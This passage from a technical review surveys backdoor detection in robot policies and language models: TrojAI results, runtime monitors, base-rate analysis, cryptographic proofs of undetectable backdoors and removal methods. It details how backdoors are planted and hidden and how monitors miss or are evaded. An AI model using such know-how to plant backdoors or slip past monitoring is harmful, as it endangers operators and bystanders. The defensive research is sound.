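| Sensitivity to observations | 0.99 | 0.98 |

SRI's 0.98 is the most impressive of these results because the team hadn't adjusted that detector for the second task. The tasks are closely related, though, with the same 7 by 7 view, learning algorithm and lethal lava.

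Weight analysis is also fast. ICSI's detector checked the whole set of LavaWorld policies in about ten minutes, while a single PolicyCleanse search takes about six hours. But weight analysis produces only a probability, with no trigger that the evaluator could replay to confirm the result or show to a supplier. One of the teams suggests using weight analysis to screen policies and a trigger search to confirm the suspicious ones.

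An attacker who knows about weight analysis could also adjust the weights to look normal. The TrojAI evaluators did not try this when they planted their reinforcement-learning backdoors, which used basic data poisoning. These results also do not show whether the detectors would recognise a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, as Vyas and colleagues did.

### Detection scores on the later tasks

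Reese and colleagues averaged the results of the better detectors in each of the three later tasks.

| Task | Labelled policies released | Policies in the test set | Detectors averaged | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 222 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Driving | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.294 |

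These averages include only detectors with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, a cross-entropy below 0.5, and results for more than half of the models, so a submission picked at random would probably do worse. The detectors are also not independent of each other, since one team supplied five of the eight in the driving task.

The memory test set is also small. If it holds 24 clean and 24 backdoored policies, a ROC-AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences between detectors could be due to chance.

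Even so, the scores are high considering that the detector has no access to the trigger. They suggest that simple poisoning of small networks leaves detectable traces, even when the policy's return looks normal without the trigger.

### Better-scoring policies were harder to classify

Reese and colleagues also looked for properties that made a policy harder to classify. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict from a policy's settings and scores whether the detector would classify it correctly. They then compared the detectors' accuracy above and below the values that seemed to matter. A policy's performance on the ordinary task was one of the strongest factors in both the memory and driving tasks.

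| Task and measure | Accuracy on lower-scoring policies | Accuracy on higher-scoring policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorful Memory, clean reward below 0.915 or at least 0.915 | 94.85% | 85.44% |
| Driving, success rate below 98.5% or at least 98.5% | 93.90% | 84.46% |

The detectors' error rate rose from 5 or 6 per cent to about 15 per cent in both tasks. A buyer choosing between suppliers would normally take the policy with the higher return, which is the kind these detectors misclassified more often.

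The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. In Colorful Memory, 17 detectors classified the same 48 policies, for a total of 816 judgements. Only 136 of these concern policies with a reward below 0.915, and they cover just eight policies. If all 17 detectors had misclassified the same one of these eight, accuracy in that group could not have exceeded 87.5 per cent, and most of the gap would have disappeared. Mistakes do cluster on a few policies, with four of the 48 accounting for 34 of the 106 mistakes. One of those four was misclassified by 12 of the 17 detectors.

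The driving task has a more even split, with 43 policies below 98.5 per cent and 37 at or above it. The gap would be about 3.9 standard errors if all 640 judgements were independent, but only about 1.4 if the eight detectors always agreed, so the real figure is somewhere in between. The method also tends to exaggerate gaps because it picks dividing lines where accuracy changes. The gap is in the same direction in both tasks, which is some reassurance. For Randomized LavaWorld, the decision trees predicted the detectors' mistakes too poorly for Reese and colleagues to draw any conclusion.

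If the effect is real, it could have several causes. For example, a backdoor may be easier to detect when planting it has disturbed the rest of the policy. A team at Indiana University developed a mathematical account of backdoors in which detectability depends on how much a backdoored model differs from a clean one, including on inputs without the trigger. A backdoored policy that performs its ordinary task extremely well probably has few of these side effects. This would explain why detectors miss high-performing backdoored policies, but not why they would raise false alarms on high-performing clean ones.

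The length of training might explain both. Ashcraft and colleagues stopped training a clean LavaWorld policy once it passed their 98 per cent check. A backdoored policy also had to enter the lava in more than 95 per cent of triggered episodes, which probably took longer. A classifier trained on such policies could learn to recognise long training instead of backdoors. If the later tasks used a similar rule, a clean policy trained for longer would tend to score better and also look more like a backdoored one. Comparing clean and backdoored policies trained for the same number of steps would test this explanation.

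Other differences between the policies affected detection about as much as their scores did. In the driving task, detection accuracy was 94.69 per cent on shallower networks and 84.38 per cent on deeper ones. It also ranged from 81.99 to 95.11 per cent depending on where one of the bystanders was placed. If deeper networks drive better, some of the apparent effect of driving success on detection could be due to depth.

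The mix of clean and backdoored policies could also contribute to the 9-point gaps. In each task, Reese and colleagues divided the policies by how reliably they carried out the backdoor behaviour. Exactly half fell on each side, so this probably just separates backdoored policies from clean ones. Detectors were about 5 points less accurate on the half that seems to be backdoored. If more of the high scorers were backdoored, that would explain only part of the gaps.

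The pattern doesn't hold across the whole programme. In an image-classification round from 2021 and a round on Android malware, detectors had more trouble with less accurate models. Reese and colleagues say they couldn't reach a definite conclusion because they couldn't control these performance measures.

The trials also contain few policies that perform poorly. Ashcraft and colleagues analysed only policies that had learned the intended behaviour, and NIST set aside models that fell short of its accuracy criteria. The comparison is therefore mostly between good policies and very good ones. An evaluator with labelled policies can at least measure a detector's error rate separately on those with the highest returns, because the overall rate may understate the error on the policies people buy.

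### Using a detector on other models

NIST's *Results* page warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset it was measured on and doesn't indicate a detector's general quality. The evaluators tested this by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's later submissions also worked on some earlier models.

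The evaluators also checked for overfitting, in which a detector learns the quirks of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. Several detectors did better on the published models than on the hidden ones. One team's early submissions did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones, and its next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones. The detectors did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the teams don't seem to have learned the test set through repeated submissions. These checks covered only image classifiers, so it is unknown how much the reinforcement-learning detectors were overfitted.

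A method that works for one kind of model may fail on another. ICSI's weight summaries had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and two malware tasks, but only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on another malware task. Detection also tended to get worse as networks grew, and many of TrojAI's reinforcement-learning policies were very small. A large network doing a simple task has many more weights than it needs, so a backdoor can be spread thinly across them.

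The need for labelled examples is a bigger practical problem. The teams had between 48 and 238 labelled policies for each reinforcement-learning task, built by the same people who built the hidden ones. A buyer usually has one policy and no labels. To use these methods, the buyer would have to train dozens of clean and backdoored policies for the same task, ideally with the supplier's network design and learning algorithm, and guess what kind of backdoor to plant. That is feasible for a grid puzzle but may not be for a large robot policy.

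If the supplier built the policy by fine-tuning a public model, having that original model helps a great deal. The evaluator can subtract its weights and examine only what changed. TrojAI trained models from scratch wherever it could, partly because backdoors in fine-tuned models were too easy to detect by analyzing the weights.

Later rounds supplied fewer examples, to push the teams towards methods that need less data. One of the most successful methods trained several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then compared their weights with those of the suspect model. Backdoored models tended to differ from their students in ways that clean models didn't.

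All four reinforcement-learning tasks also used backdoors that make the agent fail, by entering lava, choosing the wrong object or driving at an obstacle. None included a backdoor like PNAct's, which keeps the return normal while the safety cost rises. Weight analysis might catch such a backdoor because it doesn't depend on the return.

### Language models in the same programme

In the language-model rounds, detection could depend heavily on what the backdoor did. In a round from April 2024, each trigger phrase made the model produce a fixed piece of text. Detectors from two groups, a Purdue and University of Massachusetts team and SRI, had a ROC-AUC of 1.00, although the test set held only 12 models. These backdoors were easy to detect because the models had effectively memorised the triggers and responses. Given the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a backdoored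 model would complete the phrase. The Purdue and Massachusetts detector relied on the same effect in the response, where the first word of the planted text makes the rest very likely to follow. In a wider test on 125 language models, it averaged 0.98.

For the next round, in October 2024, the evaluators used instruction-tuned models and planted a change in behaviour instead of a fixed text. One backdoored model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a made-up product, often writing a new advertisement to suit the question, so a detector had no single sentence to recover. The teams also had only 11 labelled models to learn from and 136 to classify.

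Reese and colleagues report that the detectors submitted for this round had a ROC-AUC below 0.6, little better than chance. The detectors' cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than giving every model a 0.5 probability of being backdoored, so they must have been confidently wrong about many models.

Detectors had mixed results on backdoors that work only some of the time. For a question-answering round from 2023, the evaluators ran the teams' detectors on models whose triggers were much less reliable than usual, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. They also ran the four best detectors from the April 2024 round, all of which had scored 1.00 on the original test, on 12 such models left over from that round. The results varied widely, and the worst of the four did no better than guessing.

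## Detecting adversarial control while the policy runs

Testing before deployment depends on the evaluator finding the trigger or something close to it. Once the policy is in use, the adversary has to supply the trigger, so a monitor that checks every step will be running when it appears. In Colorful Memory, the monitor needs only the episode in which the adversary uses the triggering wall pattern, while a tester might need 30 million episodes to encounter that pattern by chance.

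Recognising the trigger is the hard part, because the monitor has no example of it and often has only a few steps to classify something odd as an attack or not. Most monitors start from recordings of the policy in an environment that the owner trusts. The owner measures some property of the observations, the activity inside the network or the actions in those runs, and sets a threshold that ordinary runs rarely cross.

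### Cleaning the observations

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, clean every observation before the policy receives it, without trying to decide whether it contains a trigger. The owner collects observations from trigger-free runs, works out the main directions in which they vary, and calls the space they span the safe subspace. If the columns of U are those directions, each observation o becomes

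o′ = UUᵀo

When the adversary adds a trigger δ, the policy receives UUᵀo + UUᵀδ. The second term is zero if the trigger is orthogonal to the safe subspace.

Suppose a camera has two pixels that are always equally bright in ordinary use. The safe subspace is the line where both values are equal. A trigger that adds 2 to one pixel and subtracts 2 from the other changes (5, 5) to (7, 3), and the projection restores (5, 5). A trigger that adds 2 to both pixels gives (7, 7), which is already on the line, so the projection doesn't change it.

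The guarantee is that the policy will perform nearly as well with the trigger as without it. It requires enough clean observations to estimate the subspace, and a trigger that lies outside it. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tested the second condition in Breakout. The original trigger was a white square in a corner of the screen, and cleaning removed it. They replaced it with a missing tile in the wall that the player knocks down. Tiles disappear all the time in Breakout, so the safe subspace has to allow for missing ones. The cleaned image still contained the trigger, and the policy's score didn't recover however many clean samples they used. (The game's rules make it practically impossible for that tile to go missing by itself, so the trigger looks like normal play without occurring in it.)

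Results differ on whether cleaning lowers normal performance. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis show a policy scoring at least as well after cleaning as it did without a trigger. In the tests for *BehaviorGuard*, the same defence raised the triggered Breakout score from 33 to 221 but cut the clean score from 445 to 212. Clean scores also fell by 61 per cent in Space Invaders and 46 per cent in Seaquest. The amount of clean data may explain some of the difference, since the *BehaviorGuard* timing test allowed at most 20,000 observations for estimating the subspace, while Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used up to 32,768. Cleaning also increased the time needed to run 1,000 episodes in the timing test from 14 minutes to 77.

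### Watching the network's activations

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis then examined the network's activations, the outputs of its individual units, using a version of LavaWorld instead of Breakout. Their backdoored agent walked into the lava whenever extra lava squares formed a cross with the main river. They recorded the activations of 64 units over 10,000 trigger-free episodes and noted the range that contained the middle 96 per cent of each unit's values. The detector counts how many activations fall outside their ranges and flags the episode if there are too many. On an ordinary observation, about 2.6 of the 64 units would be out of range anyway.

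The best version caught 92 per cent of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of clean ones. It takes little computing and doesn't alter the policy's behaviour. But the researchers used triggered episodes to choose it from nine kinds of range with 80 thresholds each. An owner has no triggered episodes, and would probably get a worse result. The trial also covered only one backdoored agent. A clean agent's activations might well change too when it saw an unusual cross of lava, so an alarm doesn't prove that the policy has a backdoor.

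### Watching the actions

*BehaviorGuard* ignores the trigger and looks for drift in the policy's action probabilities. The owner runs the policy without a trigger and records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. At each later step, the drift score is

drift = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Suppose a policy can go left or right, and the probability of left is usually 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A step where that probability is 0.7 has a drift score of 0.25. If a trigger makes the policy certain to go left, the score is 4. But a clean policy can also be certain about a move it rarely makes, so one high score is weak evidence of a trigger. A score counts as high if it exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores, which happens on one clean step in 20. *BehaviorGuard* therefore intervenes only after five high scores in a row.

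Since the score doesn't use reward, it can work where reward-based methods perform poorly. Against an attack that kept the altered training rewards within the natural range, *BehaviorGuard* restored all of the lost performance on average, while BIRD restored 64 per cent. On four Atari games, *BehaviorGuard* had a ROC-AUC above 0.90. In two-player robot contests, drift is harder to interpret because a robot's actions vary with its opponent's even without an attack. There the method also had to measure how abruptly the distribution of drift scores changes. With both measures, it caught 88 to 92 per cent of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 45 to 52 per cent using drift alone.

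Calibration took 1,000 episodes and about 19 minutes. The monitor slowed the policy by about 18 per cent and had little effect on clean scores.

*PolicyGuard* judges each step in the context of what came before it. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction. The variance is small near examples the model has seen and large far from them. In the simplest case, with one recorded step at a distance d from the new one,

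variance = 1 − e^(−d²)

so a step at distance 0.5 has a variance of 0.22 and one at distance 2 has a variance of 0.98. The real model measures distance between summaries of the observations and actions so far, and learns from 20,000 clean episodes. It was built to process complete episodes, which a monitor doesn't have while the policy is still running. *PolicyGuard* therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes, calculates the variance for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

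*PolicyGuard* had an average ROC-AUC of 0.86 both for image triggers in Atari games and for triggers that consist of an opponent's movements. It needs no access to the network, which helps when the backdoor is outside the network. In one test, ordinary program code switched to a second, failing policy when the trigger appeared. *PolicyGuard* scored 0.87 on the Atari versions of this attack. STRIP, an older method that checks how a network's output responds to altered inputs, scored 0.48 on them, down from 0.90 on the usual Atari backdoors.

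The error rates for single steps are less encouraging. Against the inception attack in Pong, *PolicyGuard* caught 75 per cent of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean ones, or about 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. They usually learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards. Like the policies in the earlier backdoor experiments, a backdoored vision-language-action model can perform its ordinary tasks almost normally.

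Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, designed a monitor for triggers that occupy a small part of the image. The model divides each image into patches and processes them through many layers. At each layer, the monitor estimates how uncertain the model is about each patch:

uncertainty = V / (S + V)

V is the number of entries in the model's vocabulary, and S is a total that grows with the evidence for those entries. In clean runs, uncertainty varies across the scene. In the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues studied, the trigger made uncertainty nearly uniform in the later layers. The monitor combines this uniformity with other signs, such as unusual variation in the first layer, and compares the result with a threshold set using clean runs.

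The tests covered two attacks in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The monitor caught 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for the first attack, BadVLA, and all 2,000 for the second, INFUSE. Neither test produced a false alarm in 2,000 clean runs. Monitoring clean runs added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each call to the policy, which took just over 100 milliseconds by itself.

*TMT* (2026) describes a monitor for robots doing tasks that were not in its calibration data. One part checks whether the model's internal representation of its inputs resembles those from clean runs. The other predicts how the representation H will change from one layer ℓ to the next:

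change = (H at layer ℓ+1 − H at layer ℓ) / σ at layer ℓ

where σ is the usual size of the change. A large prediction error raises an alarm. The first part can raise one independently.

The researchers fitted this monitor on clean runs of three LIBERO tasks and tested it on others. They also ran *TrustVLA* for comparison. BadVLA uses a white patch to make the robot fail. GoBA uses an object in the scene to make the robot pick up the wrong thing. DropVLA uses a red dot and the word "carefully" to make the gripper open.

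| Attack | Monitor | Detected, familiar tasks | False alarms, familiar tasks | Detected, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadVLA | *TMT* | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| BadVLA | *TrustVLA* | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | *TMT* | 95.4% | 0.6% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| GoBA | *TrustVLA* | 18.6% | 22.2% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | *TMT* | 100% | 1.3% | 73.6% | 0% |
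| DropVLA | *TrustVLA* | 10.0% | 21.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

*TrustVLA* did as well as its rival on the white patch, so the reproduction seems sound. Its poor results on DropVLA are less surprising, because part of that trigger is a word and Fu and colleagues claim to cover only visual triggers. GoBA's trigger is a physical object, which is closer to the kind they claim to cover. A robot reaching for the wrong object still makes ordinary-looking movements, and its internal activity may look ordinary too.

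The results for *TMT* on new tasks depend on an earlier attack. The second part of the monitor checks only one pair of adjacent layers, which is selected after the first part flags a suspicious run on a familiar task. The selected pair is the one where that run's prediction errors were most abnormal. Without the second part, the monitor would have caught 0.6 per cent of GoBA runs and 15.2 per cent of DropVLA runs on new tasks. A robot that first meets its trigger during a new task would therefore have much less protection than the table suggests. *TMT* also describes the comparison as post hoc, so the researchers may have made some choices after seeing results.

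### False alarms when the surroundings change

All these monitors treat unfamiliarity as a sign of attack, but ordinary distribution shift also produces unfamiliar observations and actions. RND, for example, learns what the robot's usual states look like. When tested on GoBA with familiar tasks, it raised an alarm in 85.8 per cent of attacked runs and 3.4 per cent of clean ones. On new tasks, it raised an alarm in only 0.6 per cent of attacked runs but 37.4 per cent of clean ones.

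Too little calibration data has a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues set their threshold from only five clean samples, 17.2 per cent of other clean samples crossed it, compared with 2.5 per cent when they used 40. These figures come from a separate test on saved measurements, so they aren't comparable with the 2,000 complete runs. *PolicyGuard* also became much less accurate once random noise in the observations exceeded 0.2.

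Even with a low false alarm rate, false alarms can far outnumber real ones, because attacks are rare. Suppose an adversary triggers a backdoor in one episode in 10,000, and the monitor has the error rates of the LavaWorld activation detector. In 10,000 episodes, the monitor will raise about 300 false alarms and probably one real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would require 30,000 clean episodes without an alarm. Fu and colleagues' 2,000 clean runs put the rate for each attack below 0.15 per cent, which is good, but that bound is still 15 times the rate needed in this example.

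*BehaviorGuard* says the owner may need to recalibrate the monitor when the robot gets a new job or moves to a new building. The runs used for recalibration have to be free of triggers. If the adversary can get the trigger into them, the monitor may learn to treat it as normal.

An adversary who knows about the monitor can also try to make triggered behaviour look familiar. *PolicyGuard* tested this in two robot contests by trying to plant backdoors that used less unusual actions. The backdoor either did not work or noticeably damaged normal play, and the monitor's scores still rose. Fu and colleagues trained two backdoored models to resemble clean ones internally, and their monitor caught all 50 triggered runs of each. These results are encouraging, but the tests were small and run by the monitors' own designers. *BehaviorGuard* leaves such attacks to future work.

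### Whether the alarm comes in time

A monitor can prevent harm only if it raises the alarm before the damage is done. The LavaWorld activation detector judges a whole episode, so its alarm could come after the agent has died. *BehaviorGuard* and *PolicyGuard* can check an action after the policy has chosen it but before the robot carries it out.

*PolicyGuard* scored only the first four steps after each trigger. Backdoored agents typically take at least seven bad steps to fail, so an alarm within four leaves time to intervene. If errors at different steps were independent, an alarm that needs three flagged steps out of four would catch 74 per cent of attacks in that window at the Pong error rates. It would also go off in 0.4 per cent of clean four-step windows, or at least once in about 17 per cent of clean 200-step episodes divided into such windows. Requiring only one flagged step would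 catch nearly every attack, but 35 per cent of clean windows would set off the alarm. Errors probably cluster in practice, so an owner should measure these rates on complete episodes.

*BehaviorGuard* can first intervene on the fifth suspicious step, and by default it replaces each suspicious action only half the time. If an Atari agent fails after seven bad steps, *BehaviorGuard* can act on only the last three, and there is a 1 in 8 chance that it replaces none of them. It can't stop an attack that needs only one or two actions.

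The same problem arises with the robot arms. *TMT* raised the alarm against BadVLA as soon as the trigger appeared. Against DropVLA on new tasks, the average delay was 5.7 calls to the policy, not counting the attacks it missed. Each call produces a short series of movements, so a robot holding a knife may well have opened its gripper before the alarm.

### Responding to an alarm

Stopping is often the safest response for a robot arm on a bench, but a car on a motorway or a humanoid in mid-step can't safely stop at once. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis suggest handing control to a person, which works only if someone is ready to take over in time. *PolicyGuard* suggests a safe default action. For a moving machine, that could mean a simple backup controller that slows it down without using the learned policy or the suspect sensor.

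*BehaviorGuard* replaces a suspicious action with the one the policy took most often at the same step number in clean runs. This raised the Breakout score with the trigger present from 33 to 518. The result is hard to explain, because the most common action at step 300, for example, has little to do with where the ball is in the current run, and the protected policy scored only 465 without a trigger. Choosing actions by step number would be risky for a robot whose surroundings change between runs.

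Another response is to repair the image and carry on. After an alarm, Fu and colleagues' system hides small regions of the image to find one whose removal brings the score back to normal, then fills that region in from its surroundings. If it can't repair the image, it reports this so that the robot can halt. On a real arm, the backdoored policy without a trigger succeeded in 17 of 30 runs on one task and 28 of 30 on another. The trigger cut this to 1 of 30 on each task, and the repair raised it to 15 and 24.

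*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method, Bera, which erases patches that have unusual features and attract unusual attention in the network's later layers. Across two policies and four tasks on real robots, it reduced the attack success rate from 90–97 per cent to 3–13 per cent. Success without the trigger fell by at most one trial in 30. With one of the policies, the robot completed its original task in 74 per cent of triggered trials, so it sometimes failed at the task even when Bera prevented the adversary's action. Bera did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. Any method that erases patches could also erase a real object that the robot needs to avoid.

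The fallback gives an adversary a new way to control the system. If an alarm makes a delivery robot stop, someone who wants it to stop can set off the alarm on purpose, perhaps without knowing of any backdoor. An evaluator should therefore test the policy, monitor and fallback as one system, and count unwanted stops among the outcomes an attacker might seek.

The recording of an alarm may contain the trigger. The owner can replay the recording in a simulator and on a clean policy, which is much easier than searching for an unknown trigger, as *Plan2Cleanse* does. *TMT* also used known triggers to repair its backdoored policies, by training a copy of each policy to act with the trigger as the original did without it. Success on the original tasks with the trigger present rose from at most 0.4 per cent to between 92 and 96 per cent, and success without it fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

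## What a passed test does and does not establish

### Base rates

The chance that a tested policy has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are as well as on how accurate the test is. Suppose 1 per cent of the policies on sale have a backdoor, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the clean ones. For 10,000 policies, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
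| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

A flagged policy has a backdoor with probability 90/585, or about 15 per cent. A policy that passes has one with probability 10/9,415, or about 0.1 per cent. A flag is a good reason to test further but weak grounds for accusing a supplier.

If the adversary designs backdoors to evade this detector, and it catches only 10 per cent of them, 90 of the 100 backdoored policies pass. The probability that a passed policy is backdoored rises to 90/9,495, or 0.95 per cent. This is close to the buyer's starting estimate of 1 per cent, so the buyer has learned almost nothing from the test. A buyer who still assumes the detector catches 90 per cent of backdoors will underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine.

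Nobody knows the true base rate, but the effect of a pass on the odds doesn't depend on it:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The multiplier is 0.105 when the detector catches 90 per cent of backdoors and 0.947 when it catches 10 per cent. The high detection scores in TrojAI's reinforcement-learning trials came from backdoors not designed to evade the detectors, so a buyer facing a careful adversary can't use those scores as d.

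A second detector helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one misses. Two independent detectors with the original error rates would cut the probability of a backdoor after two passes to about 0.01 per cent. If both miss the same backdoors, the probability stays at about 0.1 per cent. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both look for bad outcomes after an opponent's moves, so they probably miss many of the same backdoors.

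### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can hide a backdoor in a classifier from every practical detector. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

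A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For every such test,

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) ≈ 0

This makes d equal to f, so the multiplier is 1 and a pass leaves the buyer at 1 per cent.

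The company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. A signature scheme has a secret key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature from the public key alone. The backdoored model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original model. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing inputs that other people have altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make a new one.

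Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, which is not disguised. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove undetectability against such a reader only for some training methods. In one of these, random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The malicious trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, then follows the honest procedure on honest data. Spotting the pattern would require solving a lattice problem believed to be hard enough to protect encryption against quantum computers.

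This second backdoor is easier to copy because the adversary activates it by adding the same key to every input. Anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting the original. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an attacker without the key can efficiently outperform one who has it. A trained attacker might therefore show that such a model is unsafe without revealing the backdoor.

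Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a backdoor for deep networks that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect from the weights. Someone with the backdoor's key can change any input substantially while barely changing the network's output, and nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. The proof requires a frozen random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs.

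*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that works with any training method and is undetectable even to someone with all the weights, provided that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it computes the same thing but nobody can work out how, which a supplier might do to protect trade secrets. The construction is purely theoretical, because the kind of obfuscation it needs is far too slow for practical use. A buyer can also keep the condition from being met by refusing obfuscated networks.

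In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to standard pre-trained image classifiers. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights have added noise, and ordinary training would not produce such a model.

### From classifiers to policies

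None of these proofs is about reinforcement learning, but part of the argument still applies. A policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions is a classifier at each step, so a supplier could in principle add a signature check to it. The adversary would then need to set exact values in the policy's input. Someone who has broken into the robot's sensor data could do that, but someone holding up a printed pattern would struggle because camera noise changes the values. Noise is not a dependable defence, though, because according to the 2022 paper, error-correcting codes can make the signature survive some of it.

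The results about inspecting a network's weights apply less well to reinforcement learning. They depend on special features, such as a random first layer that training doesn't change, whereas reinforcement learning normally adjusts every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not establish whether their hidden patterns would survive further training.

The proofs also concern the model before anyone triggers it, so they don't guarantee that the trigger, or what the robot does next, will look normal. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who receives a suspect function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. The backdoored function differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender uses examples of the function's ordinary behaviour to predict its output on that input, then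 checks whether the actual output matches.

This works if the function comes from a simple enough family. Simplicity here means a low VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. With about m examples, the prediction is wrong with probability at most roughly

VC/m + mε

The first term is ordinary prediction error, and the second is the chance that the examples include an altered answer. With a VC dimension of 100, ε of one in a million and 10,000 examples, each term is 1 per cent. Repeating the prediction with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable.

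Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, and Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence of this kind exists for general circuits. Their model also assumes that the trigger is random, but a robot's adversary can often choose it. The result supports monitoring as a second chance to catch a backdoor, but does not guarantee that any particular monitor will work.

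Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, is more optimistic about backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples. Planting one requires the attacker's training run to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the run and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way either. In experiments on four language models, no setting produced a backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated reconstruction.

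The defender needs examples of the trigger, and a buyer who has never seen an attack has none, so the argument becomes useful once a monitor has recorded some attacks. It doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights or hidden in the random numbers used for training. Kaneko extends it to poisoned preference data. Poisoned rewards look similar, but a simulator that changes the effects of actions does more than alter labels.

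### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. It gives the example of a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks P for x + u and y − u, then asks P to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61 per cent of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. An adversary who corrupted the answer for one particular x and y would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

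The paper applies the same idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates. Taking the median over many such lines removes the effect of occasional bad answers. In the basic version, errors can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Other versions handle polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs.

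A simpler defence, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the suspicious input. An adversary who knows how much noise to expect can corrupt the model's answers throughout the region those copies cover. The defender can avoid this by querying points far from the input, but only by knowing something about the correct answers. For a robot, the best action is rarely close to a simple function of a camera image, and several actions may be equally good. The inputs the policy encounters also depend on its earlier actions. These guarantees therefore don't cover a typical robot policy.

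Practical removal methods have no such guarantees. Reese and colleagues describe one called SEAM, which trains a model on random labels until both its task performance and any backdoor are gone, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset. Another TrojAI method corrects the network's activations using 300 clean reference images. On traffic-sign classifiers, triggers still worked about 7 per cent of the time after this correction. In a separate test, using reference images from a different domain raised the trigger success rate from 18 to 29 per cent. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't a safe substitute, because the 2022 paper proves that a supplier can build a network that gradient descent doesn't change at all. A buyer could notice such a network, though, since further training would have no effect.

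### Evaluating a purchased robot policy

Suppose a hospital buys a policy for a robot that carries medicine along its corridors. The supplier delivers the weights and a simulator.

The evaluators start with the threat model. Visitors can walk beside the robot, move objects and stick paper on the walls. An intruder on the hospital's network might be able to alter sensor data, and the supplier controlled the training. The hospital lists outcomes it can't accept, including hitting someone, leaving the permitted corridors and unlocking the medicine drawer in the wrong place.

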